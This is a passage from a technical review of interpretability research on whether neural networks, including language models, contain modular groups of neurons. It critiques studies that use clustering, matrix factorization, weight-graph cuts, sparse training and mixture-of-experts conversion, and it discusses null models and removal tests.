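Text length can create groups too. Yu and colleagues named their groups by asking a language model what the texts that most activated each group had in common. With five groups, the answers were instructions to adopt a persona, short direct queries, text in languages other than English, creative writing, and programming problems. A neuron that fires with strength 10 on the first token of every text and is otherwise silent has an average activation of 1 on a text of 10 tokens and 0.01 on a text of 1,000. Neurons like this would form a "short queries" group even though they have nothing to do with queries. Yu and colleagues found that neurons linked to information retrieval and direct queries are concentrated in layers 1 and 2, and they conclude that the early layers identify and process information, but a simple effect of length could also produce this concentration.

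They also present a heatmap in which each group of neurons is active on its own texts and fairly inactive on the others. The search maximises exactly the values it shows, so the heatmap is less impressive than it looks. They did not run ULCMOD on shuffled activations to see how good a heatmap it would produce from noise.

A rough calculation suggests it would pass that test easily. If all the table entries were independent noise, a neuron's average over 700 texts would typically differ from zero by about 1/√700 ≈ 0.04. Choosing the best of 10 groups for each neuron would raise its average to about 0.06, whereas ξ for 10 groups in the largest model was 0.70. So the neurons do vary together across texts, but a shared response to topic, language or length would be enough to cause this, as with the two independent code neurons above. Yu and colleagues did not remove any group to see which abilities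 the model would lose.

Another difficulty is the requirement that each neuron belong to only one group, even if it matters for both code and mathematics. Yu and colleagues treat the assigned group as the neuron's primary function and suggest looking for its other functions afterwards.

### Letting groups overlap

Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, allow a neuron to belong to many groups. They record the activations of one layer in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximate it as a product of two smaller matrices:

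A ≈ ZY, with every entry of Y at least zero

Each column of Z gives every neuron's weight in one group, which can be positive or negative. Each column of Y gives the strength of every group on one token. The technique is called semi-nonnegative matrix factorization because only Y has to be nonnegative. Groups can therefore be added but not subtracted, which tends to produce groups that resemble parts of a whole.

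For example, suppose a layer has three neurons and two groups with weights (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). If the first group has strength 2 on some token and the second has strength 1, the predicted activations are 2 × (1, 1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 1) = (2, 3, 1). The middle neuron belongs to both groups, so a method that assigned it to only one would describe the other incorrectly.

The fitting procedure starts from random matrices and alternates between updating Z and Y. It finds the Z that minimises the squared error for the current Y, then improves Y by multiplying each entry by a nonnegative number, so no entry becomes negative. To make the groups small, it keeps only the largest 1% of the weights in each column of Z and sets the rest to zero, which leaves about 143 neurons per group in Llama 3.1 8B.

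This method has two advantages over ULCMOD for explaining a layer: it works on individual tokens and keeps the signs of activations. A gated neuron that promotes a word in some contexts and suppresses it in others can therefore have a positive weight in one group and a negative weight in another. The weights can also be used to calculate what the group adds to the layer's output, Σⱼ zⱼvⱼ, where zⱼ is neuron j's weight and vⱼ its output vector. If two neurons always fire together but have opposite output vectors, the method will still group them, but their contributions to this sum will cancel.

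### Detecting and steering concepts

Shafran and colleagues tested the groups on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. Their main dataset had only 200 sentences, written by a language model to illustrate 20 concepts. They looked for 100 to 400 groups per layer.

The researchers first checked whether each group responds to a recognisable concept. A language model described what the group's most strongly activating contexts had in common, such as "historical documentation". It then wrote five new sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones. For each sentence, the researchers took the highest similarity between the group's weights and the activations on any token. The group's score was the logarithm of the ratio between the average for the matching sentences and the average for the neutral ones, so a positive score means the description predicted the group's behaviour. In most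 layers, more than 75% of the groups had positive scores.

The main comparison was with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), separate networks trained to rewrite activations as sparse sums of learned features. The groups did about as well as large public SAEs and better than SAEs trained on the same 200 sentences. The second result is weak evidence because SAEs usually train on far more text. Shafran and colleagues report that the small dataset made their SAEs unstable, with features that were either active too widely or never active.

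To test whether a group can change what the model writes, the researchers steered the model with each group as it continued the phrase "I think that". They used seven strengths with both positive and negative signs, and generated eight continuations for each setting. A language model graded the continuations from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well they expressed the concept, and each group's score was its best result across the settings. The groups scored higher than the SAE features in every layer tested. They often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activity on 72 neutral sentences from the average on 72 sentences about a known concept.

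Steering is a much stronger test than a classifier's accuracy because it intervenes on the model, but it does not show that the model relies on the group when it writes about the concept without steering. The size of the advantage over SAEs is also uncertain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, describes the method as competitive with SAEs in small-scale evaluations but notes that systematic large-scale comparisons are still limited.

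The most informative result comes from GPT-2, where Shafran and colleagues found one group of neurons for each day of the week. The seven groups shared a core of neurons, and each also had some of its own. The weekend days shared more neurons with each other than with the weekdays. The day groups overlapped little with randomly chosen groups, so the core probably isn't just a set of neurons that are always active.

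They then amplified each set of neurons separately in GPT-2 Large. Amplifying the shared core raised the logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying the neurons unique to one day raised that day's logit. It also lowered the logits of other days in 40 of 42 cases. For example, amplifying Thursday's neurons raised the logit of "Thursday" by 4.5 and lowered that of "Saturday" by 1.7.

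This is close to a double dissociation, except that the researchers amplified neurons instead of removing them. Overlap matters here because a method that puts each neuron in only one group would either merge the seven days or separate the core from the neurons that distinguish the days, and it would not record that each day uses both.

Like Yu and colleagues, Shafran and colleagues did not use shuffled activations as a null model. They note that different random starting points can lead to different groups, but did not compare starting points rigorously.

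### Neurons that fire alike may be redundant

Clustering methods usually assume that neurons with similar activity work together. *Hedonic Neurons* (Chowdhury, Nijasure and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption directly in versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B fine-tuned to score pairs of search queries and documents.

Their main measure compares the effects of removing two neurons separately and together. Let s be the score with both neurons in place, s₋ᵢ and s₋ⱼ the scores with one of them removed, and s₋ᵢⱼ the score with both removed. Then

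Δᵢⱼ = s − s₋ᵢ − s₋ⱼ + s₋ᵢⱼ

Suppose that s = 10. If removing either neuron lowers the score to 4, and removing both also lowers it to 4, then Δ = 10 − 4 − 4 + 4 = 6. Each neuron is useless without the other. If removing either one changes nothing but removing both lowers the score to 4, then Δ = 10 − 10 − 10 + 4 = −6, and the neurons are redundant. (Chowdhury and colleagues describe a positive value as meaning that joint removal has more effect than the two separate removals combined. The formula implies the reverse. In the first case, the joint removal costs 6 points and the separate ones cost 12 in total.)

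Measuring Δ for every pair would take too long, so they estimated it from derivatives. They also tried a faster score that needs no ablation. It multiplies the correlation between two neurons' activations by 1 − |cos θ|, where θ is the angle between their output vectors. The score is highest for neurons that fire together and have perpendicular output vectors, and zero for neurons whose output vectors are parallel or exactly opposite.

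An algorithm borrowed from game theory forms the groups, which are called coalitions. It samples many small sets of neurons to estimate each neuron's three best partners. It then looks for a set that contains the best partners of all its members, makes that set a coalition, removes it and repeats with the remaining neurons.

The table shows their results for the Llama model trained to rank documents by relevance. "Removing" a neuron here means restoring the weights it had before the extra training. The last column gives the drop in ranking quality on new queries. A perfect ranking scores 1, and the full model scores 0.75.

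| How the groups were formed | Average Δ between pairs | Loss when one group is removed |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| K-means on activations | −0.13 | 0.03 |
| Hierarchical clustering | −0.09 | 0.04 |
| Coalitions, correlation score | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Coalitions, ablation score | 0.11 | 0.14 |

The coalitions were chosen for a high Δ, so their lead in the middle column proves little. The negative values for the clustering methods are more interesting because they show that neurons that fire alike were more redundant than neurons chosen at random, in all three models and on all three tasks. The last column suggests that the coalitions matter more to the model than ordinary clusters do. Coalitions range from 2 neurons to more than 150, but random groups of matching sizes had little effect.

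These results concern changes made by brief extra training on narrow tasks, so they may not apply to the functions a model learns from ordinary text. A group of neurons can also be redundant and still be a module. Shilov and colleagues describe six neurons in Llama 3.1 8B that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". Removing any one of them does almost no damage, but removing several together disrupts the prediction. A search for positive Δ could miss this group, even though its neurons serve the same function.

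### What would show that the groups are real

Clustering returns groups even when the data has no natural divisions. Sorting people by height and cutting the list into five equal parts puts people of similar height together, but it does not show that there are five kinds of people. Neurons might likewise vary smoothly in how much they respond to code, formality or sentence length, with no gaps between groups. K-means would still divide them into groups, and a heatmap would still show each group active on its own texts.

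Comparison with shuffled activations cannot rule this out, because shuffling destroys the smooth variation along with any groups. A better null model would generate artificial activations with the same correlations between neurons as the real ones but no separate clusters. If a method found equally tight groups in the artificial data, the boundaries between its groups would be arbitrary. Controlling for topic requires a separate test that shuffles each neuron's activations only among tokens from the same kind of text. The two code neurons that scored z = 45 would score about zero on this test, while neurons that respond to the same tokens within code would still score high.

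Real groups should also reappear when one repeats the analysis on different text or from a different random start. Some pairs of neurons will be grouped together again by chance. If one randomly divides 4,096 neurons into 128 groups of 32, then does so again, two neurons that shared a group the first time have a 0.8% chance of sharing one the second time. Agreement well above this would show that the grouping is stable, but not that it is functional, since a grouping by text length could also be stable.

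Only the removal test can show that a group is functional, and it should use text that was not used to find the group. The whole group should be removed at once, because redundant neurons look unimportant when removed one at a time. Neurons with similar estimated effects on predictions may be better candidates than neurons that are only active together, but they would still have to pass the test.

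## Groups found by clustering weights, and networks trained to be modular

Groups based on activations depend on which texts the researcher runs through the model. The weights are the same for every text, so some researchers look for groups in the weights instead. Most of this work uses small image classifiers, often perceptrons, in which each neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer. There is much less evidence on language models, and it is more recent.

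### Cutting a network into clusters

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) treats a perceptron as a graph. Each neuron is a node, and the strength of the link between two neurons in neighbouring layers is the absolute value of the weight between them. This discards the sign, so equally strong excitatory and inhibitory connections are treated the same.

A good division of the graph keeps strong links inside clusters and leaves only weak ones between them. The paper scores a division by its normalized cut, or n-cut:

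n-cut = Σₖ W(Xₖ) / vol(Xₖ)

Here W(Xₖ) is the total strength of the links leaving cluster Xₖ, and vol(Xₖ) is the sum of its neurons' total link strengths. Each term is therefore the share of a cluster's connections that lead outside it, and a lower n-cut means a cleaner division. Dividing by vol(Xₖ) discourages splitting off a single weakly connected neuron, which would often give the lowest score otherwise. A lone neuron's term is 1, the worst possible, because all its links lead outside the cluster.

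For example, suppose neurons A and B in one layer connect to C and D in the next. The links A–C and B–D have strength 4, and A–D and B–C have strength 1. If the clusters are {A, C} and {B, D}, the links leaving each cluster have a total strength of 2 and each cluster has a volume of 10, so the n-cut is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Pairing A with D and B with C gives 1.6. Grouping by layer gives 2, the maximum, because neurons in the same layer have no links to each other. The clusters therefore span layers, and two neurons in one layer share a cluster only if they connect strongly to the same neurons in other layers.

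A network with a thousand neurons has far too many possible divisions to check. Spectral clustering solves an easier problem, in which each neuron i gets a number fᵢ instead of a cluster. It looks for numbers that make

Σ Aᵢⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ)², summed over pairs of neurons

as small as possible, where Aᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between i and j. Strongly linked neurons then get similar numbers. Giving every neuron the same number makes the sum zero, which is no help, so the algorithm also finds the next-best solutions that are independent of this one. (Technically, these are the eigenvectors of D⁻¹(D − A) with the smallest eigenvalues, where the diagonal matrix D holds each neuron's total link strength.) In the example, the next-best solution gives +1 to A and C and −1 to B and D, which is the right division. To find k clusters, the algorithm computes k numbers for each neuron and runs k-means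 on them.

### Trained networks against shuffled ones

An n-cut is hard to interpret without a comparison. An untrained network is the wrong comparison here because the trained networks were pruned, and sparse networks are easier to cut whether or not they have learned anything. The perceptrons in the 2020 paper had four hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the researchers pruned 90% of the weights during the second half of training. When they used random images with random labels, which the networks failed to learn, pruning still lowered the average n-cut from 2.34 to 2.09.

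Shuffling the weights within each layer solves this problem. It keeps the number of zeros and the sizes of the other weights, and changes only which neurons they connect. The networks that had learned nothing scored 2.08 after shuffling, so pruning alone explains their low n-cut.

The table shows results for networks trained on real images and divided into four clusters. The researchers made 320 shuffled copies of each network. Dropout switches off random neurons at each training step.

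| Images | Dropout | Networks with a lower n-cut than all their shuffles | Average n-cut | Average n-cut after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | No | 7 of 10 | 2.00 | 2.04 |
| MNIST (digits) | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.04 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | No | 10 of 10 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | Yes | 10 of 10 | 1.73 | 2.01 |
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | No | 1 of 10 | 2.06 | 2.00 |
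| CIFAR-10 (objects) | Yes | 9 of 10 | 1.84 | 2.00 |

Most of the networks divide into clusters only slightly better than their shuffled versions. Dividing the n-cut by four gives the share of an average cluster's connections that lead outside it. This share is 50% for MNIST networks trained without dropout, compared with 51% after shuffling, and in the best case it is 43%, compared with 50%. The paper calls the trained networks "rather monolithic in an absolute sense". Five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks trained without dropout were harder to divide than all of their shuffled versions.

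The shuffle also spreads connections evenly across neurons, so a trained network might be more clusterable than its shuffled versions only because pruning left some neurons with many connections and others with few. The researchers therefore also ran a stricter test, shuffling only the nonzero weights and leaving the zeros in place. The trained networks they show are still more clusterable than these shuffled versions, though by less, so part of the effect comes from which connections pruning removes.

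I would put the most weight on a different control, in which the researchers trained networks on 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels, few enough to memorise. All ten networks trained without dropout were more clusterable than the same networks with their weights shuffled. Their average n-cut was 1.88, the same as for networks trained on Fashion-MNIST.

These data contain no subtasks for a cluster to correspond to. Networks therefore seem to develop clusterable wiring when they fit data of any kind, which also complicates the hypothesis that modules mirror the structure of the training data. Before pruning, these networks were no easier to divide into clusters than untrained ones, so the result may not apply to dense models.

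### What the clusters do

Two later papers supersede the 2020 one. One reaches the same broad conclusion about wiring. The other, *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021), tests whether the clusters have specific functions. It covers perceptrons and convolutional image networks. In the convolutional networks, a "neuron" is a whole channel, meaning a filter applied across the image.

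Hod and colleagues split each cluster by layer and compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. They measured how much accuracy the network lost without each group, and how unevenly that drop was spread across image classes. They also generated an image to activate each group as strongly as possible. If one image can strongly activate a whole group, the group's neurons probably respond to related features.

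The table shows results for clusters based on weights across the whole network. In the last three columns, a value of 1 means the clusters scored the same as random groups. A value of 0.68 corresponds to roughly half the random groups' average, and 1.21 to roughly one and a half times it.

| Network | Fisher statistic for accuracy loss (0.98 by chance) | Accuracy loss | Unevenness across classes | Response to one image |
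|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 | – |

The Fisher statistic and the accuracy-loss column seem inconsistent because the statistic averages −log p, where p is a cluster's rank among the random groups. A few clusters whose removal is exceptionally damaging can raise this average even when most clusters are ordinary. In three of the five networks, removing a typical cluster did less harm than removing random neurons. The method is therefore better at finding a few important groups than at dividing a whole network into meaningful parts.

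The clusters were also not specific to particular classes. In VGG-16, removing a cluster did more damage than removing a random group, but the damage was spread more evenly across classes. The clusters may still be specialised, since a network's internal subtasks might be detecting edges or textures rather than dogs or ships. Clusters based on correlated activations responded more strongly to a single image, with scores of up to 1.38 in the CIFAR-10 network, but neurons chosen because they fire together should be easy to excite together.

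### Similar inputs, different effects

Wiring includes both what a neuron reads and what it affects, and the two can suggest different groups. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, compared them in 249 small perceptrons trained on MNIST, with two hidden layers of 64 neurons. They used eight measures of similarity between neurons. Two of them, in simplified form, are

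upstream similarity = |Cov(hᵢ, hⱼ)|

downstream similarity = |average of (∂y/∂hᵢ) · (∂y/∂hⱼ)|

where hᵢ is the activation of neuron i and y is the list of the network's ten output scores. The upstream measure is high when two neurons respond to inputs in similar ways. The downstream one is high when small changes to either neuron would push the outputs in similar (or opposite) directions.

For each measure, Lange and colleagues searched for the clusters with the highest modularity score Q. The upstream measures produced largely similar clusters, as did the downstream measures, but the upstream clusters had little in common with the downstream ones, so neurons that receive similar information need not have similar effects. Untrained networks had the same mismatch, and training reduced it only slightly.

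This is the same problem as with the French and plural neurons in the made-up layer, but measured in trained networks. Clustering neurons by their input weights, a common way of building experts, also has this problem because input weights describe only upstream connections. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that recognising digits may not have a modular solution, so the mismatch could be smaller on tasks with clearer parts.

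Dropout raised the modularity score more than any other technique they tried, while barely changing the number of clusters. They had expected it to lower modularity by spreading each function over many neurons. They think the score rose because dropout makes neurons into near-copies of each other, so that a backup is available when one is switched off. This may also explain the low n-cuts of the dropout networks in the 2020 paper. A network can thus score as more modular because its neurons are more redundant, even if its functions are no more separate.

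### Connections between feed-forward layers in transformers

The n-cut does not apply directly to transformers. Their feed-forward layers are connected through the residual stream, whose axes are largely arbitrary, so a graph built from individual weights could give different clusters for two equivalent versions of the same model. The dot product between one neuron's output weights and a later neuron's input weights does not depend on the choice of axes, so it better measures how strongly the two are connected.

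Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, used these dot products to ask how many earlier components a neuron depends on. They studied four GPT-2 models, with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-0.5B. Before the activation function, the input to neuron i is a sum:

zᵢ = (1/Z) Σₛ cₛ (wᵢ · uₛ) + bᵢ

Here s runs over earlier neurons, the dimensions of earlier attention outputs, the token's initial vector and some constant terms. Each component has an activation cₛ and an output vector uₛ, wᵢ is the neuron's input weights, bᵢ is a constant, and Z is the factor by which the model normalises the residual stream. Knittel and Pfister ranked the components by how much their contributions vary across text:

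relevance = (wᵢ · uₛ)² × Var(cₛ / Z)

A component ranks low if it points in an irrelevant direction or if its activation hardly changes. They kept the top-ranked components, set all the others to their average activations, and checked whether the neuron still received nearly the same input.

Keeping 5% of the components gave an AUROC above 0.9 in most layers. AUROC is the probability that the approximated input is higher on a random token where the neuron is clearly active than on one where it isn't, so guessing would give 0.5. Keeping a random 25% of the components gave only about 0.7 to 0.86 in the models' middle layers. The first feed-forward layer needed as little as 1%, because it depends mostly on the current token.

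Small errors could still add up across layers, so Knittel and Pfister also applied every neuron's selection at once and measured how well the model predicted text. Predictions barely changed at moderate sparsity. The advantage over keeping the most variable components began to shrink between 10% and 5% for the two smaller GPT-2 models, around 15% for the two larger ones, and between 25% and 15% for Qwen. Qwen's neurons are gated, so the selection has to approximate two inputs per neuron.

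These percentages still represent a lot of connections. A neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small can receive input from over 40,000 earlier components, so 10% is over 4,000. In GPT-2 XL, 10% is over 37,000. Fewer matter on any one token because most neurons are inactive. If 5% of neurons are active and 10% of those are relevant, only 0.5% of neurons contribute much.

Random selection is also an easy baseline to beat, because ranking would help even in a network with no structure. If the dot products were random draws from a bell curve and the components varied independently and equally, the top 10% would carry about 44% of the variance, and the approximated input would have a correlation of √0.44 ≈ 0.66 with the real one. The trained models seem to do better, but running the same procedure on shuffled weights would show how much of the sparsity comes from training.

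Sparse connections, like sparse activations, do not imply groups, because neurons in a group would have to share inputs or targets. Knittel and Pfister found that the layers just before a neuron usually supply a disproportionate share of its inputs, but this is a pattern between layers rather than between groups within them. They also tested only whether the components they kept were sufficient, so the ones they removed might be able to do the same job.

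### Networks with known subtasks

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows in advance what the modules should be. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, avoided this problem by training networks on tasks made up of known subtasks. After freezing the weights, they used examples of a single subtask to train a mask that keeps or deletes each weight, with a penalty for every weight kept. The surviving weights are the candidate module. Inverting the mask deletes only those weights, which shows whether the subtask needs them.

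The study looked at whether networks specialise, using different weights for different functions, and whether they reuse parts, using the same weights whenever they need the same function. Networks that learned both addition and multiplication specialised to some extent, sharing fewer weights in the hidden layers than at the input and output.

To test reuse, they trained networks to compute a + b and c + d (both modulo 100), with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. A network could in principle use one adder for both sums. The table shows the accuracy of a feed-forward network that received one pair of numbers at a time.

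| Weights kept | a + b | c + d |
|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 100% |
| Only those selected for a + b | 100% | 1% |
| All except those selected for a + b | 20% | 94% |
| Only those selected for c + d | 1% | 100% |
| All except those selected for c + d | 92% | 21% |

Guessing would be right 1% of the time. This is a clear double dissociation between two copies of the same function, since the network had learned addition twice. Csordás and colleagues conclude that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on whether the computation is the same. They suggest that routing different data to a shared part is hard to learn, because the weights that move the data also transform it.

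This makes it harder to interpret a module in a language model. A group that passes the removal test for addition might handle addition in only one kind of context, while copies elsewhere in the model handle it in others. Deleting the group would then leave much of the model's arithmetic intact, and understanding it would not explain how the model adds in general.

The same pattern appeared on SCAN, a task of translating commands such as "jump twice" into actions. Csordás and colleagues trained a transformer and a recurrent network on all kinds of commands, then trained masks on examples that left out combinations involving "jump". The weights kept by the masks did poorly on the missing combinations, even though the same rules govern them. Both networks apparently had weights for particular combinations instead of one general rule.

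However, these modules are sets of weights, and two of them can connect to the same neurons, so a network could be modular in this sense without having any separable groups of neurons.

Networks with known structure also provide a test of clustering methods. *Cross-Layer Clustering for Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* applies spectral clustering to learned pieces of a network's weights, grouping pieces whose importance rises and falls together across inputs. The method recovered the correct circuits in synthetic models whose circuits were known. This shows that it can find modules where they exist, but not how common they are in ordinary models.

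### Rewarding separation during training

If ordinary training does not produce clean clusters, one can change the training. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, measured clusterability as

C = (squared weights inside clusters) / (all squared weights)

The best division into two clusters that they found in an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had C = 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. They report similar results for Pythia-70m, a small language model. They then divided neurons into four fixed clusters and trained networks to minimise the usual loss minus λC, which penalises weights between clusters.

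The loss in performance from modular training depended on the task. A one-layer transformer learned modular addition perfectly with every component fully divided, and the modular CIFAR-10 network was over 95% accurate on every class. But a modular version of a Gemma model with about a billion parameters did worse than the ordinary version on chemistry problems.

Modular training made the CIFAR-10 network easier to interpret by shrinking its circuits, the sets of components that each carry out a particular task. This is useful but unsurprising, since a circuit inside one isolated cluster cannot include neurons from the others. The clusters were no more specialised than those of ordinary networks. In the CIFAR-10 network, one cluster was necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but clusters in the ordinary network specialised too. In GPT-2 and Pythia, a single cluster could rarely predict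 correctly alone, with or without modular training. An earlier paper by Golechha, Cope and Schoots (2024), which Golechha later withdrew, had a more optimistic title, *Training Neural Networks for Modularity aids Interpretability*.

The choice of clusters may partly explain the language-model results. Golechha and colleagues made each cluster a block of neighbouring neurons. This is harmless in a new network, because the order of the neurons is arbitrary and training can adapt to the blocks. But GPT-2, Pythia and Gemma were already trained, so fixed blocks would split any groups these models had already formed.

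### Training with very few connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, imposed sparsity without choosing any clusters. They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a target loss with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. The circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with the same overall loss. Removing a circuit and keeping everything else severely harmed performance on the task, so the circuits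 were necessary as well as sufficient.

Some circuits were small enough to understand completely. In the quotation-mark circuit, one feed-forward neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records which type it is. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes (neurons and other channels) and 9 connections.

Even this circuit is not a separate module in its wiring. Its four main components have 41 connections, and the circuit uses only 9 of them. Gao and colleagues also found that only some of the circuit's nodes have the same meaning across all the training text.

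Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of similar ability, and the researchers had difficulty scaling them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) measured the gain without choosing tasks in advance. They removed one feed-forward weight at a time, and a language model wrote a rule describing where the predictions changed. For a rule to pass, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else had to undo at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of all tokens and keep working on new text.

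| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python by Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, same design and stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 0.4% |

In the two story models, which give the fairest comparison, sparsity raised the share of weights with a reliable rule about sixfold. Part of the gap is probably because a single weight in a dense model has so little effect that there is hardly anything to describe. Even in the sparse models, at least 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule.

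### Why this does not show that ordinary models are modular

Training a network to be modular shows that a modular solution exists, but not that ordinary training finds it. Nothing in ordinary training discourages a dense model from using the same neurons for several tasks if doing so lowers its loss. The comparisons with ordinary models in these studies suggest that they are not modular. Dense models needed circuits 16 times larger for the same tasks, and the clusters in ordinary networks were barely cleaner than chance.

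Sparse models might use the same algorithms as dense ones, in a form that is easier to read. Gao and colleagues found some evidence of this. One of their sparse models averages a signal from the opening brackets over all the preceding text to determine how many brackets should close a list. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. It did, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

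They also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type. The same procedure had a weaker effect with a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon. These results suggest that the two models represent some of the same information. But the training pushed the sparse model to match the dense one, and a shared signal can come from 2 neurons in one model and 200 in the other.

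## Running a dense model on a few groups at a time

If different tokens need different groups of neurons, a layer should work almost as well when it runs only a few groups for each token. Researchers test this by converting a trained dense model into a mixture of experts. They split each layer's neurons into equal groups, add a router that picks a few groups to run for each token, and measure how much of the original performance remains.

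Splitting the layer into groups doesn't change its output, because running every group gives the same sum over neurons as before. Any loss in performance comes from the groups that the router skips.

### The MoEfication experiment

Zhang, Lin and colleagues built their co-activation graph for an experiment of this kind. They fine-tuned T5 models with 60 million to 3 billion parameters, using a separate copy for each task. The three main tasks were judging a sentence's sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and answering reading-comprehension questions.

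They split each layer into groups of 32 neurons in three ways. The first method cut the co-activation graph. The second clustered neurons by their input weights, since neurons whose input weights point in similar directions should fire on similar tokens. It used balanced k-means, a version of k-means that makes all clusters the same size. The third method, a control, cut the neurons into blocks in their original order, which amounts to a random split because the order is arbitrary.

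They also tried several ways of choosing groups. The ideal method computes the whole layer first, adds up the positive activations in each group, and picks the groups with the highest totals. This saves no computation, but it shows roughly how well a grouping could do with a perfect router. A more practical router is a small network trained to predict those totals from the token's vector. The simplest routers need no training and compare the token's vector with either the average of a group's input weights or the input weights of one random member.

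The table shows accuracy on the sentence-inference task when T5-Large runs 20% of its feed-forward neurons. The full model scores 89.5%, and guessing would score about 33%.

| How the router chooses | Random groups | Clusters of input weights | Co-activation groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal choice | 87.3% | 88.8% | 89.1% |
| Trained network | 84.1% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Average input weights | 75.9% | 66.3% | 81.4% |
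| One member's input weights | 36.3% | 36.4% | 68.5% |

Larger models could run with a smaller share of their neurons. The 3-billion-parameter T5 kept nearly 98% of its performance on the sentiment and inference tasks with 10% of its neurons, while the smallest model needed 30% to 40%. Zhang, Lin and colleagues concluded that trained transformers learn functional partitions.

### Why random groups do so well

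The results with random groups make that conclusion hard to accept as it stands. With the ideal choice of which random groups to run, accuracy fell by only 2.2 percentage points on inference, 0.3 on sentiment and 1.3 on reading comprehension. Even when the trained router chose, the random groups kept 92% to 98% of the full model's accuracy on the three tasks.

Sparsity explains much of this. On the sentiment task, about 100 of T5-Large's 4,096 neurons are active in a typical layer. Running 20% of the layer means running 26 groups, or 832 neurons, about eight times as many as are active. If the groups matched the active neurons perfectly, four groups would be enough. If the 100 active neurons were scattered at random over the 128 groups, some groups would contain two or three by chance, and the best 26 groups would contain about 57. Those groups would account for an even larger share of the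 total activation, because the ideal choice favours groups with strongly active neurons. A layer with no co-activating groups could therefore do fairly well on this test.

The difference between clustered and random splits is better evidence for groups. With the trained router, clustered splits scored 3.4 points higher than random ones on inference, 1.3 to 1.8 higher on sentiment and about 4 higher on reading comprehension. Much of the gain came from making the groups easier to predict. When the trained router replaced the ideal choice of groups, the inference score fell by 3.2 points for random groups but by only 1.3 and 1.6 for the two kinds of clusters. Neurons in a cluster respond to similar inputs, so a small network can predict which tokens will need them.

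The bottom row of the table shows that a single random member of a co-activation group is a useful guide to the whole group, which looks even more impressive. But the co-activation score tends to group frequently active neurons together, so a router that always ran those groups, whatever the token, might also do reasonably well. This is a serious possibility because Zhang, Lin and colleagues fitted the groups and the router to the same narrow task as the model. Their comparison of routers omits one that runs the same 26 groups on every token, and including it would have settled the matter.

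### Fine-tuning with some groups switched off

Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023), in *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, used the same kind of clusters to test whether a model learns new tasks better when some of its groups are off during fine-tuning, rather than to make the model faster.

They clustered input weights into 64 groups and used the average input weights of each group as the router. For a group of m neurons, the router's score is

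((1/m) Σᵢ wᵢ) · x = (1/m) Σᵢ (wᵢ · x)

The router scores each group by the average input to its neurons before the activation function, so it needs no extra parameters. It can choose badly when the inputs within a group differ widely. If four ReLU neurons receive inputs of 10, −5, −5 and −5, their average is −1.25 and their total activation is 10. Four neurons that each receive 1 have a total activation of only 4, but the router prefers them because their average is higher. The router therefore works well only if the clustering groups together neurons that respond alike.

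In the main experiments, Qiu and colleagues converted only one or two of the later layers and ran a quarter or half of the groups. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which trains small additions to the attention layers and does not change the feed-forward weights. Compared with fine-tuning the ordinary dense model, this raised average scores on eight language-understanding tasks from 84.35 to 85.09 for BERT-Large and from 84.61 to 85.45 for GPT2-XL. For Llama-30B, accuracy on the general-knowledge test MMLU rose from 56.2% to 57.1%.

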